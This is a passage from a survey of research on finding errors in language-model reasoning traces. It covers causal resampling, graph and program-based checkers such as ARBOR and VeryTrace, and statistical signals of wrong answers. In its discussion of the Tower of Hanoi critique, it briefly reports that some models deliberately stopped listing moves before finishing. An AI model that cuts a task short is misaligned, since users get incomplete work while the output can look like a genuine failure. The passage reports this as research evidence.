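Sentence 13 contains no result, and an older method would have missed its importance. That method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer, and here the model couldn't answer correctly until it had done the conversion. Across 20 traces from a distilled DeepSeek model, plans and statements of doubt or backtracking influenced the answer more than calculations did. This makes influence awkward to use for error attribution, because the sentence that sent a trace in the wrong direction may be a reasonable plan that no annotator would mark as an error.

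It also takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence means generating about 14,400 per trace. Even that many may not be enough to measure a sentence's influence, because a model often brings a removed idea back a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore measures influence only in continuations where the sentence's content never reappears.

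### Do the two kinds of dependence match?

Bogdan and colleagues also have a method that needs less computation. It blocks the model's attention to one sentence, so that later text can't draw on it directly, and measures how much the predicted words of each later sentence change. This gives a score for every pair of sentences, which Lee and colleagues could compare with the edges in their graphs.

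For both models the researchers tested, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, the scores predicted ReasoningFlow's edges no better than a rule that linked each step to the few steps before it. The researchers then inspected 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that had no edge in the graph. Seven should have had an edge. In the other 23, the steps were connected only indirectly in the text, or not at all.

This does not show that the models ignored their written reasoning. Blocking attention gives a model input unlike anything it saw in training, and Bogdan and colleagues found that the resulting scores agree only weakly with those from resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Repetition may also contribute. If a trace states the £8 three times, ReasoningFlow's rules link a later step to the first statement, but the model may use the most recent one. Blocking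 any single copy might then change very little.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar gap with a different method. They removed each part of a trace in turn and measured how much less likely the later parts became. They also asked language models to rank the earlier parts by importance, which is similar to having a model label the edges of a text graph. On GSM8K, the rankings from gpt-oss-120b, the largest model they asked, scored only 43 to 66% as high as those from removal. The scoring favours removal, since it measures how much the text's probability drops when the top-ranked parts are removed, but the gap is large.

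A path through the written steps may therefore include some that had little effect on the model's answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small subset of steps causally affects the final prediction on common reasoning benchmarks, although its test is approximate and doesn't recover the full causal graph.

A text graph could narrow a trace's errors to the two or three with a path to the answer, and resampling could then test those with a few hundred continuations instead of many thousands. That would make the causal test practical, but it would never test an error like the £6, which has no path to the answer in the graph but may still have led to it.

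## Tasks in which a program can check the steps

Much of the uncertainty in a dependency graph comes from the language models that draw its edges and judge its steps. In some tasks, a program can judge the steps instead. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A program can replay the moves, track where every disk is, and find the first illegal move without an annotator. Logic puzzles, planning problems and computer code allow similar checks.

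A program can easily read a list of moves, but not a trace of several hundred sentences in which a model suggests moves, expresses doubt about them and returns to them. Researchers have to make the model write in a fixed format, read the traces themselves, or have a language model translate them into a form the program can read.

### Replaying the moves

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the fixed format. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The researchers prompted the models to write out a complete list of moves for every solution they considered, which let a simulator check the attempts inside the trace as well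 as the final answer.

The researchers recorded where each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempted solutions appeared in the trace and which move failed first. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On harder puzzles, the wrong attempts mostly came first, and on the hardest, the model made no correct attempts. Scoring only the final answers would have shown that accuracy fell to zero, but not these patterns.

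In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, the model made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with twelve disks it went wrong before move 50. In River Crossing, it made only about four valid moves before its first error, and it failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped, although they then only had to carry it out.

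### What a failed check means

Shojaee and colleagues described the drop to zero as a collapse and took it as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning. In June 2025, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that much of it came from the test. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

One objection was that some answers were too long to fit within the 64,000-token limit. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and Lawsen counted about ten tokens per move. Twelve disks therefore need about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen need about 82,000. Some models also stopped on purpose. One wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The other, more serious objection was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models had scored zero on impossible puzzles.

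Lawsen also asked several models for a short program, instead of a list of moves, that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. There were too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it doesn't show that a model can carry out the moves without a mistake.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that most failures came much earlier. With eight disks, the first failed move was typically around the 40th of 255. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, to test whether unlucky word choices explained the failures, and it failed slightly sooner.

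Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they reached the token limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. That may explain some failures on long solutions, but it can't explain failures on River Crossing with three pairs, which has a solution short enough to write out. The criticism therefore invalidates the most dramatic results but not the failures on small puzzles. It is less clear how much these failures show about reasoning in general, especially as the models date from early 2025.

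The simulators applied the rules correctly throughout, but a score of zero could result from an illegal move, an unfinished list of moves or an impossible puzzle. Only the illegal move is an error in the reasoning, so even with an exact checker, someone has to find out which of these happened before blaming a step.

### How small errors add up

A model that rarely makes a mistake will still make one eventually if the task has enough steps. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, measured this with three tasks of 5 to 50 steps:

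- rotating and shifting the numbers in a 3 × 3 grid;
- updating seven variables that must always hold different digits;
- tracking alliances and rivalries among ten people, where each new link can imply others.

The model has to write down the full state after every step. A program compares each state with the correct one and records the first step at which they differ, which the paper calls k*. If the model gets each step right with probability p, given that it was right so far, its accuracy over N steps is

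accuracy = p^N

A model that is right on 98% of steps (p = 0.98) would finish only about 36% of 50-step tasks (N = 50) without an error, since 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36. The share of tasks still free of errors would fall below 50% at step 35.

The formula fits some tasks better than others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the variables task, the best-fitting p was 0.987, which predicts 88% accuracy at ten steps and 52% at fifty. The model scored 90% and 55%. On the grid task, the best-fitting p was 0.929, which predicts 48% and 2.5%, but the model scored 25% and 10%. Accuracy fell faster than the formula predicts at first and then levelled off, possibly because some sequences of operations are easier than others, so the risk of a mistake varies between trials.

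Once a trace contains one error, further errors can't lower its chance of being flawless. Chapra and colleagues consider p^N optimistic because an error corrupts all the steps after it, but this corruption doesn't change the chance that every step is correct. Whether the risk per step stays constant matters more.

The divergence step shows where a trial first went wrong, which accuracy does not. In Claude's failed trials, the first wrong state came on average at step 18 in the variables task and step 4 in the alliances task. The divergence step is also a better guide to the cause of failure than the first error in an ordinary trace, because the model writes each state once and has little room to backtrack.

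Still, 14.5% of all correct answers came from traces that had diverged. On the alliances task, 14 of Claude's 25 correct answers did. Each answer in that task is a single relationship between two people, so a model can easily get it right by luck.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to restate everyone's position after every operation. Claude failed all 20 of the 15-step alliance problems with or without this instruction. The instruction made the output only 6% longer, so the test provides little evidence about verbosity in general. The five models were also fairly old and none was a reasoning model, so the values of p and the divergence steps don't apply to current systems.

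### Errors in following computer code

Running code reveals the true value of every variable after every line. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict the output of 427 Python snippets without running them. Each snippet had 12 inputs: five ordinary, five at the limits of what the code allows and two invalid. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the code and the type of input.

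The program could show that a predicted output was wrong, but people had to find out why. Three of the researchers read every failed trace and looked for the first statement where it departed from the real execution. Three others reviewed their labels. The researchers sorted the failures into nine categories. The table adds up the published counts for valid inputs across all four models.

| Category | Example | Failures |
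|---|---|---|
| Computation | works out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 | 670 |
| Indexing | runs a loop that the code never enters | 127 |
| Misreported output | reaches "aaayyyaba" but reports "aaayyyaab" | 116 |
| Skipped statement | leaves out an update inside a loop | 113 |
| Unchecked fact or faulty logic | treats 2,639 as prime | 99 |
| Misread input | gets the length of the input wrong | 97 |
| Control flow | treats two different characters as equal | 89 |
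| Built-in function | can't work out a hash value | 55 |
| Hallucination | makes up large numbers instead of calculating them | 34 |

Almost half of the failures were computation errors. In the misreported outputs, the reasoning was right until the model copied out the result. A checker would miss this error if it checked every intermediate value but didn't compare the last one with the answer.

To test whether computation errors had caused the wrong answers, Abdollahi and colleagues used Python to evaluate the miscalculated expression in 439 of these failures. They gave the model the correct part of its trace and the Python result, then asked it to continue. This fixed 258 of the answers. In the rest, the model sometimes ignored the result or made a new mistake, or the trace had other problems. Letting the model try again without the correct result might also have fixed some of the 258,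 so the experiment probably overstates how many failures came from the labelled error alone.

The study covers only traces with a wrong output, so it doesn't show how often models made the same mistakes and recovered. The paper also calls its OpenAI model o4-mini in some places and GPT-4o in others, which makes the results for that model hard to interpret.

### ARBOR's tree of reasoning states

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, automated the reading too, and did so for ordinary traces with plenty of backtracking. Their system has three stages:

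1. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, gives each step one of seven labels and puts its content into a standard form. "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" come out the same.
2. A program applies the steps one by one to a tree. Each node holds a result, along with everything the model has established on the way to it.
3. Fixed rules compare each step with the tree as it stood just before, and flag failures.

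The seven labels correspond to operations on the tree.

| Operation | What the model does | What happens to the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | reaches a result | the program adds a node under the one it depends on |
| Assume | tries out a hypothesis | a new branch opens |
| Verify | checks a result | the node gains a verdict |
| Prune | rejects a result or hypothesis | the branch closes |
| Confirm | commits to an answer | the node becomes the answer |
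| Restate | repeats a result without deriving it | the node gains a note |
| Meta | makes a remark such as "Let me see" | nothing |

Because the tasks have known rules, the program can also check whether a result follows from what the model has established, whether a branch can still lead to a solution, and whether an answer is correct.

The eleven kinds of failure fall into three groups. Repetition includes deriving a result again or rechecking it when nothing has changed. "Underthinking" includes abandoning a branch that could still succeed. An unsupported deduction is a result, verdict or answer that conflicts with what the model has established.

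### One trace, from step 66 to step 113

ZebraLogic is a collection of puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and what they own or like. In Li and colleagues' main example, the small open model Qwen3-8B reaches a point where it has to consider two cases:

- **Step 66:** The model splits the problem into Case 1 and Case 2, and the tree gains two branches.
- **Step 68:** It derives a result.
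- **Step 86:** It leaves Case 2, although that branch could still lead to the solution. ARBOR flags underthinking.
- **Steps 87–88:** It derives the result from step 68 again in different words. ARBOR flags repetition.
- **Step 90:** It derives something that contradicts the assumption behind Case 1. ARBOR flags an unsupported deduction.
- **Step 112:** It rejects Case 1.
- **Step 113:** It switches away from Case 1. ARBOR doesn't flag this, because the branch is now closed.

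Simpler detectors make errors on this passage. Steps 68 and 88 share no phrase, and a measure of textual similarity links step 88 to the summary of clues at step 53. Steps 86 and 113 both contain a word that signals a change of direction, so a detector that searches for such words flags both. A process reward model does not flag the contradiction in step 90 but flags the correct rejection in step 112.

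Someone reading only the text could make the same mistakes. Whether step 86 is an error depends on whether Case 2 could still work, which the sentence doesn't show.

### Do people agree with ARBOR's flags?

Four language-model researchers read steps that ARBOR or a simpler detector had flagged and judged whether each one contained a real failure. For the table's precision and recall, the real failures are the steps the researchers confirmed, whichever detector had flagged them.

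| Failure | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| | process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| Repetition | ARBOR | 64% | 37% |
| | text similarity | 62% | 45% |
| Abandoned branch | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| | words such as "alternatively" | 27% | 62% |

ARBOR's clear advantage is in unsupported deductions, where the readers confirmed 35 of its 45 flags, compared with 4 of 43 for the process reward model. The reward model was at a disadvantage, though, because it was trained on mathematics and the researchers made it flag the lowest-scoring 1% to 2% of steps in every trace, even traces with no errors. The readers also answered a more general question about its flags, which was whether the step was wrong. The gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it, but a reward model trained on logic puzzles would be a fairer comparison.

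Tracking the state was no better than comparing the text for identifying repetition. ARBOR records a restatement separately from a second derivation, but the readers often counted both as repetition.

The 32% for abandoned branches is harder to interpret. The program can calculate whether a branch could still have led to a solution, which a person often can't tell from the text. But a flag also requires that the model really left the branch, and the program relies on the language model's step labels to determine that. Readers were undecided about 11 such cases, so the researchers showed them ARBOR's record of the branch. The readers then decided nine and agreed with ARBOR on seven of them, which hardly changed the overall precision. Each case had only one reader, so it's unknown how often readers would agree with each other.

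The labels are the weakest part of the method. On 120 reference traces averaging about 390 steps, the labelling model chose an acceptable operation for 89% to 95% of steps, depending on the task. It recorded exactly the right facts for only 78% to 85% of the steps that contained any. The program's rules are exact, but the labels it checks contain dozens of mistakes per trace. Li and colleagues used the same 120 traces to develop the labelling, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

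### Which failures go with wrong answers?

Li and colleagues ran ARBOR on 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B. Besides ZebraLogic, the tasks were the 24 Game, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, and PlanBench, in which it plans actions such as stacking blocks. They calculated an odds ratio for each kind of failure.

The odds of a wrong answer are the chance that the answer is wrong divided by the chance that it's right. An odds ratio divides the odds for traces that contain a failure by the odds for traces of the same length, on the same task, that don't. Suppose 20% of traces without a certain failure end in a wrong answer, which is odds of 0.25. With an odds ratio of 10.12, the odds for traces with the failure are 2.53, so about 72% of them end in a wrong answer. With an odds ratio of 0.98, just under 20% do, which is practically the same as without the failure.

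These are the ratios for committing to an unsupported answer and for deriving a result again. The last column compares attempts at the same problem, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems.

| Failure | Odds ratio, across problems | Odds ratio, same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Committing an unsupported answer | 10.12 | 10.25 |
| The same, only commitments later revised | 2.11 | 1.41 |
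| Deriving an unsupported result | 2.90 | 4.57 |
| Abandoning a branch that could succeed | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| Deriving a result again | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Rechecking a result for no new reason | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The ratio of 10.12 for unsupported answers is weak evidence, because ARBOR flags an answer as unsupported when it conflicts with the model's results or with the task. A final answer with this flag is therefore nearly always wrong by definition. If the count includes only answers that the model later revised, the ratio falls to 2.11. Within the same problem, it's 1.41, which could be due to chance. The 2.90 for unsupported results is better evidence, because a model can derive such a result and still answer correctly.

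The 0.98 also doesn't show that repetition is harmless. On problems that Qwen3-8B solved in one attempt and failed in another, the attempts that derived a result again were more likely to fail. Repetition may not be the cause, since a model that is already stuck may repeat itself more often. Attempts that included rechecking were more likely to succeed, perhaps because a model with a correct answer has something worth checking.

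ARBOR can also follow the tree from an error to the answer. Only 6% of unsupported results in ZebraLogic, 14% in the 24 Game and 9% in PlanBench were on the path to the final answer. This supports, using a different method, ReasoningFlow's finding that most errors do not lead to the final answer. Yet 65% of wrong answers in the 24 Game had at least one unsupported result on their path, compared with 1% of correct answers. In PlanBench, the figures were 79% and 13%, and in ZebraLogic 35% and 15%. For the 24 Game in particular, an unsupported result on the path to a wrong answer is a good candidate for the cause of the failure.

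Most ZebraLogic failures were traces that hit the token limit. Li and colleagues estimated that only about 2% of cut-off traces would have finished without their repeated steps. They based this on 441 cut-off traces from the three tasks, all on problems that another attempt had finished. More than half of the tokens in a typical cut-off trace were spent on branches that could no longer lead to a solution. This text is unnecessary, but the model can't identify it as such until it has found that the branch fails.

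These findings come from one small model on three tasks. All eleven kinds of failure also occurred in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, but the labels would need to be retuned for other model families. The method can be used only when a program can decide whether a branch is still viable, which rules out most proofs and open-ended questions.

### Translating a trace into claims that a program can check

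VeryTrace attempts something similar without separate rules for each task. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, have a language model rewrite the trace in a small formal language, in which every step states what it uses and what it concludes. The pens example from earlier would include lines such as "cost = 4 × 2, using the number of packs and the price". The method works as follows:

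1. A language model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints.
2. It then reads the trace and translates each step as an assumption, a calculation, a deduction or the conclusion.
3. A program reruns the calculations, tests any constraint written as a formula and makes sure that no step relies on a later one.
4. A language model judges the deductions and anything else that the program can't test.
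5. If a step fails, the model that wrote the trace gets a report on the problem and tries again, up to five times in all.

The translator doesn't see the trace in the first stage. If it did, it might leave out a constraint that the trace breaks, and the program would then pass the trace without testing that constraint.

On robot planning tasks, this feedback raised the success rate of a Qwen3 reasoning model from 60% to 89%. On 30 AIME problems, the rate rose from 83% to 90%, a difference of two problems. These results show that the feedback helped the model reach better answers, but they don't show whether VeryTrace correctly identified the faulty steps.

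The translator may misstate a step, so that the program checks a claim the model never made, or correct it without saying so, so the program can't detect the error. Zhong and colleagues had a language model give 400 translations accuracy scores out of ten. The average was 7.72 when VeryTrace's verdict on the trace was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. That gap is too small for a user to rely on such scores to spot a bad translation.

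Some reasoning also leaves a program little to check. The program handled 81% of the checks on calculation steps in the AIME problems, but under 3% in stories about family relationships, where a language model judged the rest. The program also can't detect when a sound calculation starts from the wrong fact, such as a misread price in the pens example, so the language model has to catch those errors too.

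VeryTrace would also have trouble with backtracking, because it accepts a trace only if every step passes. In the pens example, the £6 would count against the trace even after the model had corrected it to £8. VeryTrace requires assumptions to agree with the problem, so it has no obvious way to allow the false supposition in a proof by contradiction.

The tests mostly avoided these difficulties because the prompt asked the models to write short numbered steps and list the premises of each. Such steps are much easier to translate than the several hundred loosely connected ones in an ordinary reasoning trace. Traces with more steps also need more checks, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that very long ones could take a lot of computation to check.

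## Statistical differences between correct and incorrect traces

ARBOR and VeryTrace both need a language model to interpret every step. Researchers can use less compute by measuring something simple about each of many traces, such as its length or how often the model backtracks, and checking which measurements correlate with wrong answers, without judging individual steps. Li and colleagues found that surface signals such as the word "alternatively" were a poor guide to individual failures, but such signals may still be informative over a whole trace.

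### Holding the problem fixed

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy problem and 100 at a hard one. The traces for the easy problem are all 2,000 words long, and 90 are correct. The traces for the hard problem are all 10,000 words long, and 30 are correct. Length can't explain which attempts at either problem fail, because all traces for the same problem are equally long. Yet across the two problems, the incorrect traces average 9,000 words and the correct ones 4,000.

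In real data, differences between correct and incorrect traces can reflect how hard the problems are. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that wrong answers tend to have longer traces on three sets of mathematics problems, and that traces get longer as problems get harder. Measuring how often a behavior occurs per sentence doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), for example, models spent a larger share of the trace on new hypotheses when problems were harder.

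The solution, used in part of the ARBOR study, is to compare attempts by the same model at the same problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) used this method to study length and found that length mattered mainly on problems the model sometimes solved. On those problems, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt, and lower for shorter and longer attempts.

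### Length, review and abandoned steps

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models answer about 500 mathematics and science questions 16 times each. They calculated how far each attempt's length and correctness were above or below the average for that question, then tested whether the two differences were correlated. They also measured "review", the share of the text that checks, restates or withdraws earlier work instead of moving the solution forward.

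For most models, shorter attempts at a question were more often right, and so were attempts with less review. The pattern was clearest on hard mathematics questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception. Its mathematics attempts were more often right with more review.

This doesn't show that extra words cause errors, since the difference nearly disappeared when Wang and Reid compared attempts that followed the same plan.

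Feng and colleagues suspected that abandoned work was behind the pattern. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is

FSF = number of abandoned steps / number of all steps

In the pens example, the model abandons steps 2 and 3, so the fraction is 2/5, or 40%. Step 5 makes the answer wrong but doesn't count as failed, because the model never abandons it.

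A lower fraction of failed steps was associated with correct answers for all ten models in both subjects. Neither length nor review was associated with correct answers as consistently. The position of the first failed step made little or no difference.

Two further tests looked for a causal effect. In one, Feng and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem and chose the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On 30 AIME problems, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. The gain is useful but still only shows a correlation, because the test selected among traces without changing them.

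The other test did change the traces. The researchers took 240 traces that had ended in a wrong answer and cut each one off just after an abandoned branch. A model then continued each trace from there eight times. It also continued from just before the branch, both with and without a short summary of the branch. The table shows how often the continuations were right.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
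|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

All these traces had gone wrong, so returning to almost any earlier point might have helped. But accuracy changed little between the end of the first branch and the start of the last one, rising from 20.9% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and falling from 28.1% to 27.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the branches, although traces with only one branch make the comparison less clear. If so, a dead end can lower accuracy after the model has left it, even when no path in a dependency graph connects it to the answer.

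### Signals that change from model to model

In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) gave models logical formulas and asked whether any choice of true and false values would satisfy every clause. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or B)" is satisfiable because setting B to true satisfies both clauses, but "A and not A" isn't. A program then used keyword patterns to sort the sentences in each trace by role, such as planning, checking or backtracking.

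Sourav and Balwani's main analysis compares wrong traces from Llama3-8B with correct ones from Qwen3-14B on the same formulas. The wrong traces were about half as long, more repetitive and contained proportionally more checking, a pattern they call "premature verification collapse". But the two models may write differently even when both are right, so this comparison can't separate the effects of failure from differences in style. A supplementary analysis avoids this problem by comparing wrong and correct traces from the same model.

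| Model | Backtracking sentences, wrong / correct | Checking sentences, wrong / correct | Length in characters, wrong / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3.9% / 2.1% | 59.7% / 62.7% | 3,449 / 3,208 |
| Llama3-70B | 1.8% / 0.6% | 63.4% / 65.6% | 2,754 / 2,692 |
| OLMo2-13B | 3.2% / 0.9% | 72.8% / 79.9% | 2,107 / 2,319 |

Backtracking was denser in the wrong traces of all three models. Checking was slightly less common in them, the opposite of the result in the main comparison, but this difference was statistically significant only for OLMo2-13B. Wrong traces were longer than correct ones in some models and shorter in others. Their sequences of roles were also more varied in some models and less varied in others, by one measure.

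Even the backtracking result is weak evidence of whether a single trace is correct. The traces averaged only 27 to 41 sentences, so the difference between correct and incorrect traces amounts to less than one backtracking sentence per trace.

The features that distinguish wrong traces from correct ones also vary between tasks. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared correct and wrong traces while controlling for the model, the problem and the length. On a set of problems called H-ARC, wrong traces contained more hedging words, but there was no clear difference in repetition. Wrong traces were more repetitive on another set, Cortes, where hedging didn't clearly differ. There was no clear difference in self-correction on either set.

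The evidence on checking is mixed too. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) found that models' verification of individual steps dropped by 71% in traces that led to wrong answers. ARBOR's comparison of traces on the same problem also linked rechecking with correct answers. Feng and colleagues' review measure points the other way, possibly because it counts restating and withdrawing earlier work as well as checking it.

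### Bursts of backtracking

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examines how traces in which the model corrects one slip early differ from those in which it is still revising earlier work near the end. The study used 6,000 traces, 100 by Qwen3-8B on each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored each line for how strongly that line reconsidered earlier work.

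Lines that score above a chosen threshold belong to the same burst if each starts within 500 words of the one before. For example, if such lines start at words 1,000, 1,400, 1,800 and 6,000, the first three form a burst and the fourth stands alone.

With a threshold of 50, correct traces on the 2024 problems averaged 1.2 bursts of two or more lines, and wrong traces averaged 4.0. On the 2025 problems, the averages were 1.4 and 3.4. Much of this gap comes from length, since the median wrong trace was more than twice as long as the median correct one. Dividing the average number of bursts by the median length gives a smaller gap. On the 2024 problems, correct traces had about 0.21 bursts per 1,000 words and wrong traces had 0.27. On the 2025 problems, the rates were 0.22 and 0.23.

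The timing of the backtracking is better evidence. On the 2024 problems, strong backtracks made up about 10% of the lines in the last twentieth of wrong traces, compared with under 2% in correct traces. For 2025, the figures were about 5% and 1%. When correct traces had a strong backtrack, the first one typically came earlier than in wrong traces, so early backtracking wasn't a bad sign.

These averages pool all the problems, and hard problems account for more of the wrong traces, so difficulty may explain part of the difference. The 100 attempts at each problem would have allowed comparisons within a problem. Late backtracking could also be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, since a model that has found a convincing answer has less reason to reconsider.

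The researchers then used the bursts to discard traces likely to be wrong, and compared this with simply discarding long ones:

| Filter | Accuracy of the rest, 2024 | Discarded, 2024 | Accuracy of the rest, 2025 | Discarded, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| Over 10,000 words | 82.9% | 38.6% | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Over 12,000 words | 80.6% | 29.9% | 71.7% | 38.7% |
| Bursts | 77.8% | 47.4% | 68.0% | 55.6% |

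A moderate length limit did at least as well while discarding fewer traces. Another version used only the first 2,000 words of each trace, so that a developer could stop a failing attempt early. It stopped 22% of the 2024 traces and 27% of the 2025 ones, but the rest were correct 73.5% and 64.5% of the time, almost exactly the same as with no filter. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi present this as a gain because a fixed 2,000-word limit does far worse, but the nearly unchanged accuracy suggests that the pattern barely predicts the outcome so early in a trace.

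### Confidence as a sign of error

Length and backtracking describe a whole trace. Confidence could locate an error within the trace if it were lower on the steps models get wrong. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in a step in several ways, using the probability the model assigns to each token it writes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, compared such measures with a different kind of confidence, which needs only the text. They sampled 20 solutions to each problem and used the known answer to pick out the correct ones. In the simplest version, the confidence of step t is

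c(t) = average, over correct solutions S, of the highest similarity between t and any step in S

"Confidence" here means agreement with correct solutions, so a step can score low even when the model's own confidence in it was high. A second version represents each solution as a graph and trains a small network to recognise steps that correct solutions share. Once trained, the network can score a new trace without the correct answer.

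The table shows how well these methods detected the first error on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Each score is the chance that a method assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct step than to a randomly chosen first error, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
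| Agreement, trained graph version | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Agreement, best simple version | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| How concentrated the token probabilities were | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| The model's own verdict on the step | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Average token probability | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The trained version did best, though its lead on Phi-4-reasoning was negligible. The 0.30 means that the distilled DeepSeek model usually gave its first error a higher probability than a correct step. A model can give a mistake a high probability, especially a common one.

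GPT-4o labeled the steps for these figures, but people also checked 50 wrong traces from each of two models. In 60% of Phi-4-reasoning's traces and 80% of the distilled DeepSeek model's, the step they had identified as wrong was the one with the lowest confidence. This is promising for error attribution, but the prompt asked for a structured list of steps and their dependencies, which leaves out most of the false starts and repetition in an ordinary reasoning trace.

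Backtracking would also be a problem for this method. In the pens example, correct solutions would contain a cost of £8 and change of £2, so the £6 that was later corrected and the final £3 would probably both score low. The scores wouldn't show which one caused the wrong answer.

### Predicting whether another attempt will help

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, used token probabilities to choose what to do after a failure. Some failures are bad luck, and another attempt will probably succeed. In others, the model assigns high probability to a wrong continuation and is likely to produce it again.

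The method compares the model's probabilities with those of an earlier version, from before its final training. It measures three features of the failed traces, and each feature has its own remedy:

- If the two versions disagree across much of the trace, blend their predictions at every token.
- If the disagreement is concentrated in one place, blend them only there.
- If the model's probabilities leave room for other choices at the point of greatest disagreement, sample more randomly at that point.

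The rule applies the remedy for whichever feature is most pronounced. On 1,423 problems that small models had failed, it succeeded 37.3% of the time, compared with 37.2% for an ordinary retry. The paper emphasises a subset of 528 problems, on which the rule succeeded 28.5% of the time and a retry 16.3%. But the subset includes only problems where a retry usually fails and at least one of the tested alternatives does better, so no one can tell whether a problem belongs in it without trying the alternatives first. On the remaining problems, the rule did worse than a retry.

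The paper's results only partly support the "(But Not by Reading Them)" in its full title. In six comparisons with a method where the model explains its mistake in words and tries again, blending at one point did clearly better in two, clearly worse in two and about the same in two.

### Sorting traces and naming mistakes

These signals are most useful for deciding which traces to read closely. A length limit can do some of this with almost no effort. Sourav and Balwani also built a warning score from the order and frequency of sentence roles. It flagged 80% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the answer, typically with 23 sentences left, but only 36% of Llama3-70B's. They didn't report how many correct traces it flagged, so it isn't clear how much reading it would save.

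Islah and colleagues also used their features to tell whether a model's final training had relied on worked examples or on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They classified about 84% of cases correctly, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common method. The test was small, covering 14 combinations of model and task.

Identifying the mistake is much harder. If the result in step 5 of the pens trace had been £2 instead of £3, the answer would have been right, but the trace's length, backtracking and failed-step fraction would have been the same, so these measurements can't detect the subtraction error. Resampling from each step could show where the chance of success falls, but someone would still have to read that step to learn what went wrong.

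A statistical pattern can sometimes suggest a type of failure. Sourav and Balwani found that models which wrongly answered "satisfiable" on formulas that no assignment satisfies spent more of the trace testing assignments and less looking for contradictions. They then told Llama3-70B to split such problems into cases and search for contradictions. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 85%, compared with 10% after a general request to try again. But the new prompt also told the model that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and every formula in the test was. That hint alone could have raised the score, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models failed because they searched too little for contradictions.

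## How benchmark papers explain their models' failures

Researchers who release a benchmark usually report the scores and then explain in a page or two why the models failed. Few of them set out to study reasoning traces, so these error analyses show how people cope in practice with too much text to read. Some don't examine the individual steps at all, and others have a language model read them.

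### Avoiding the steps

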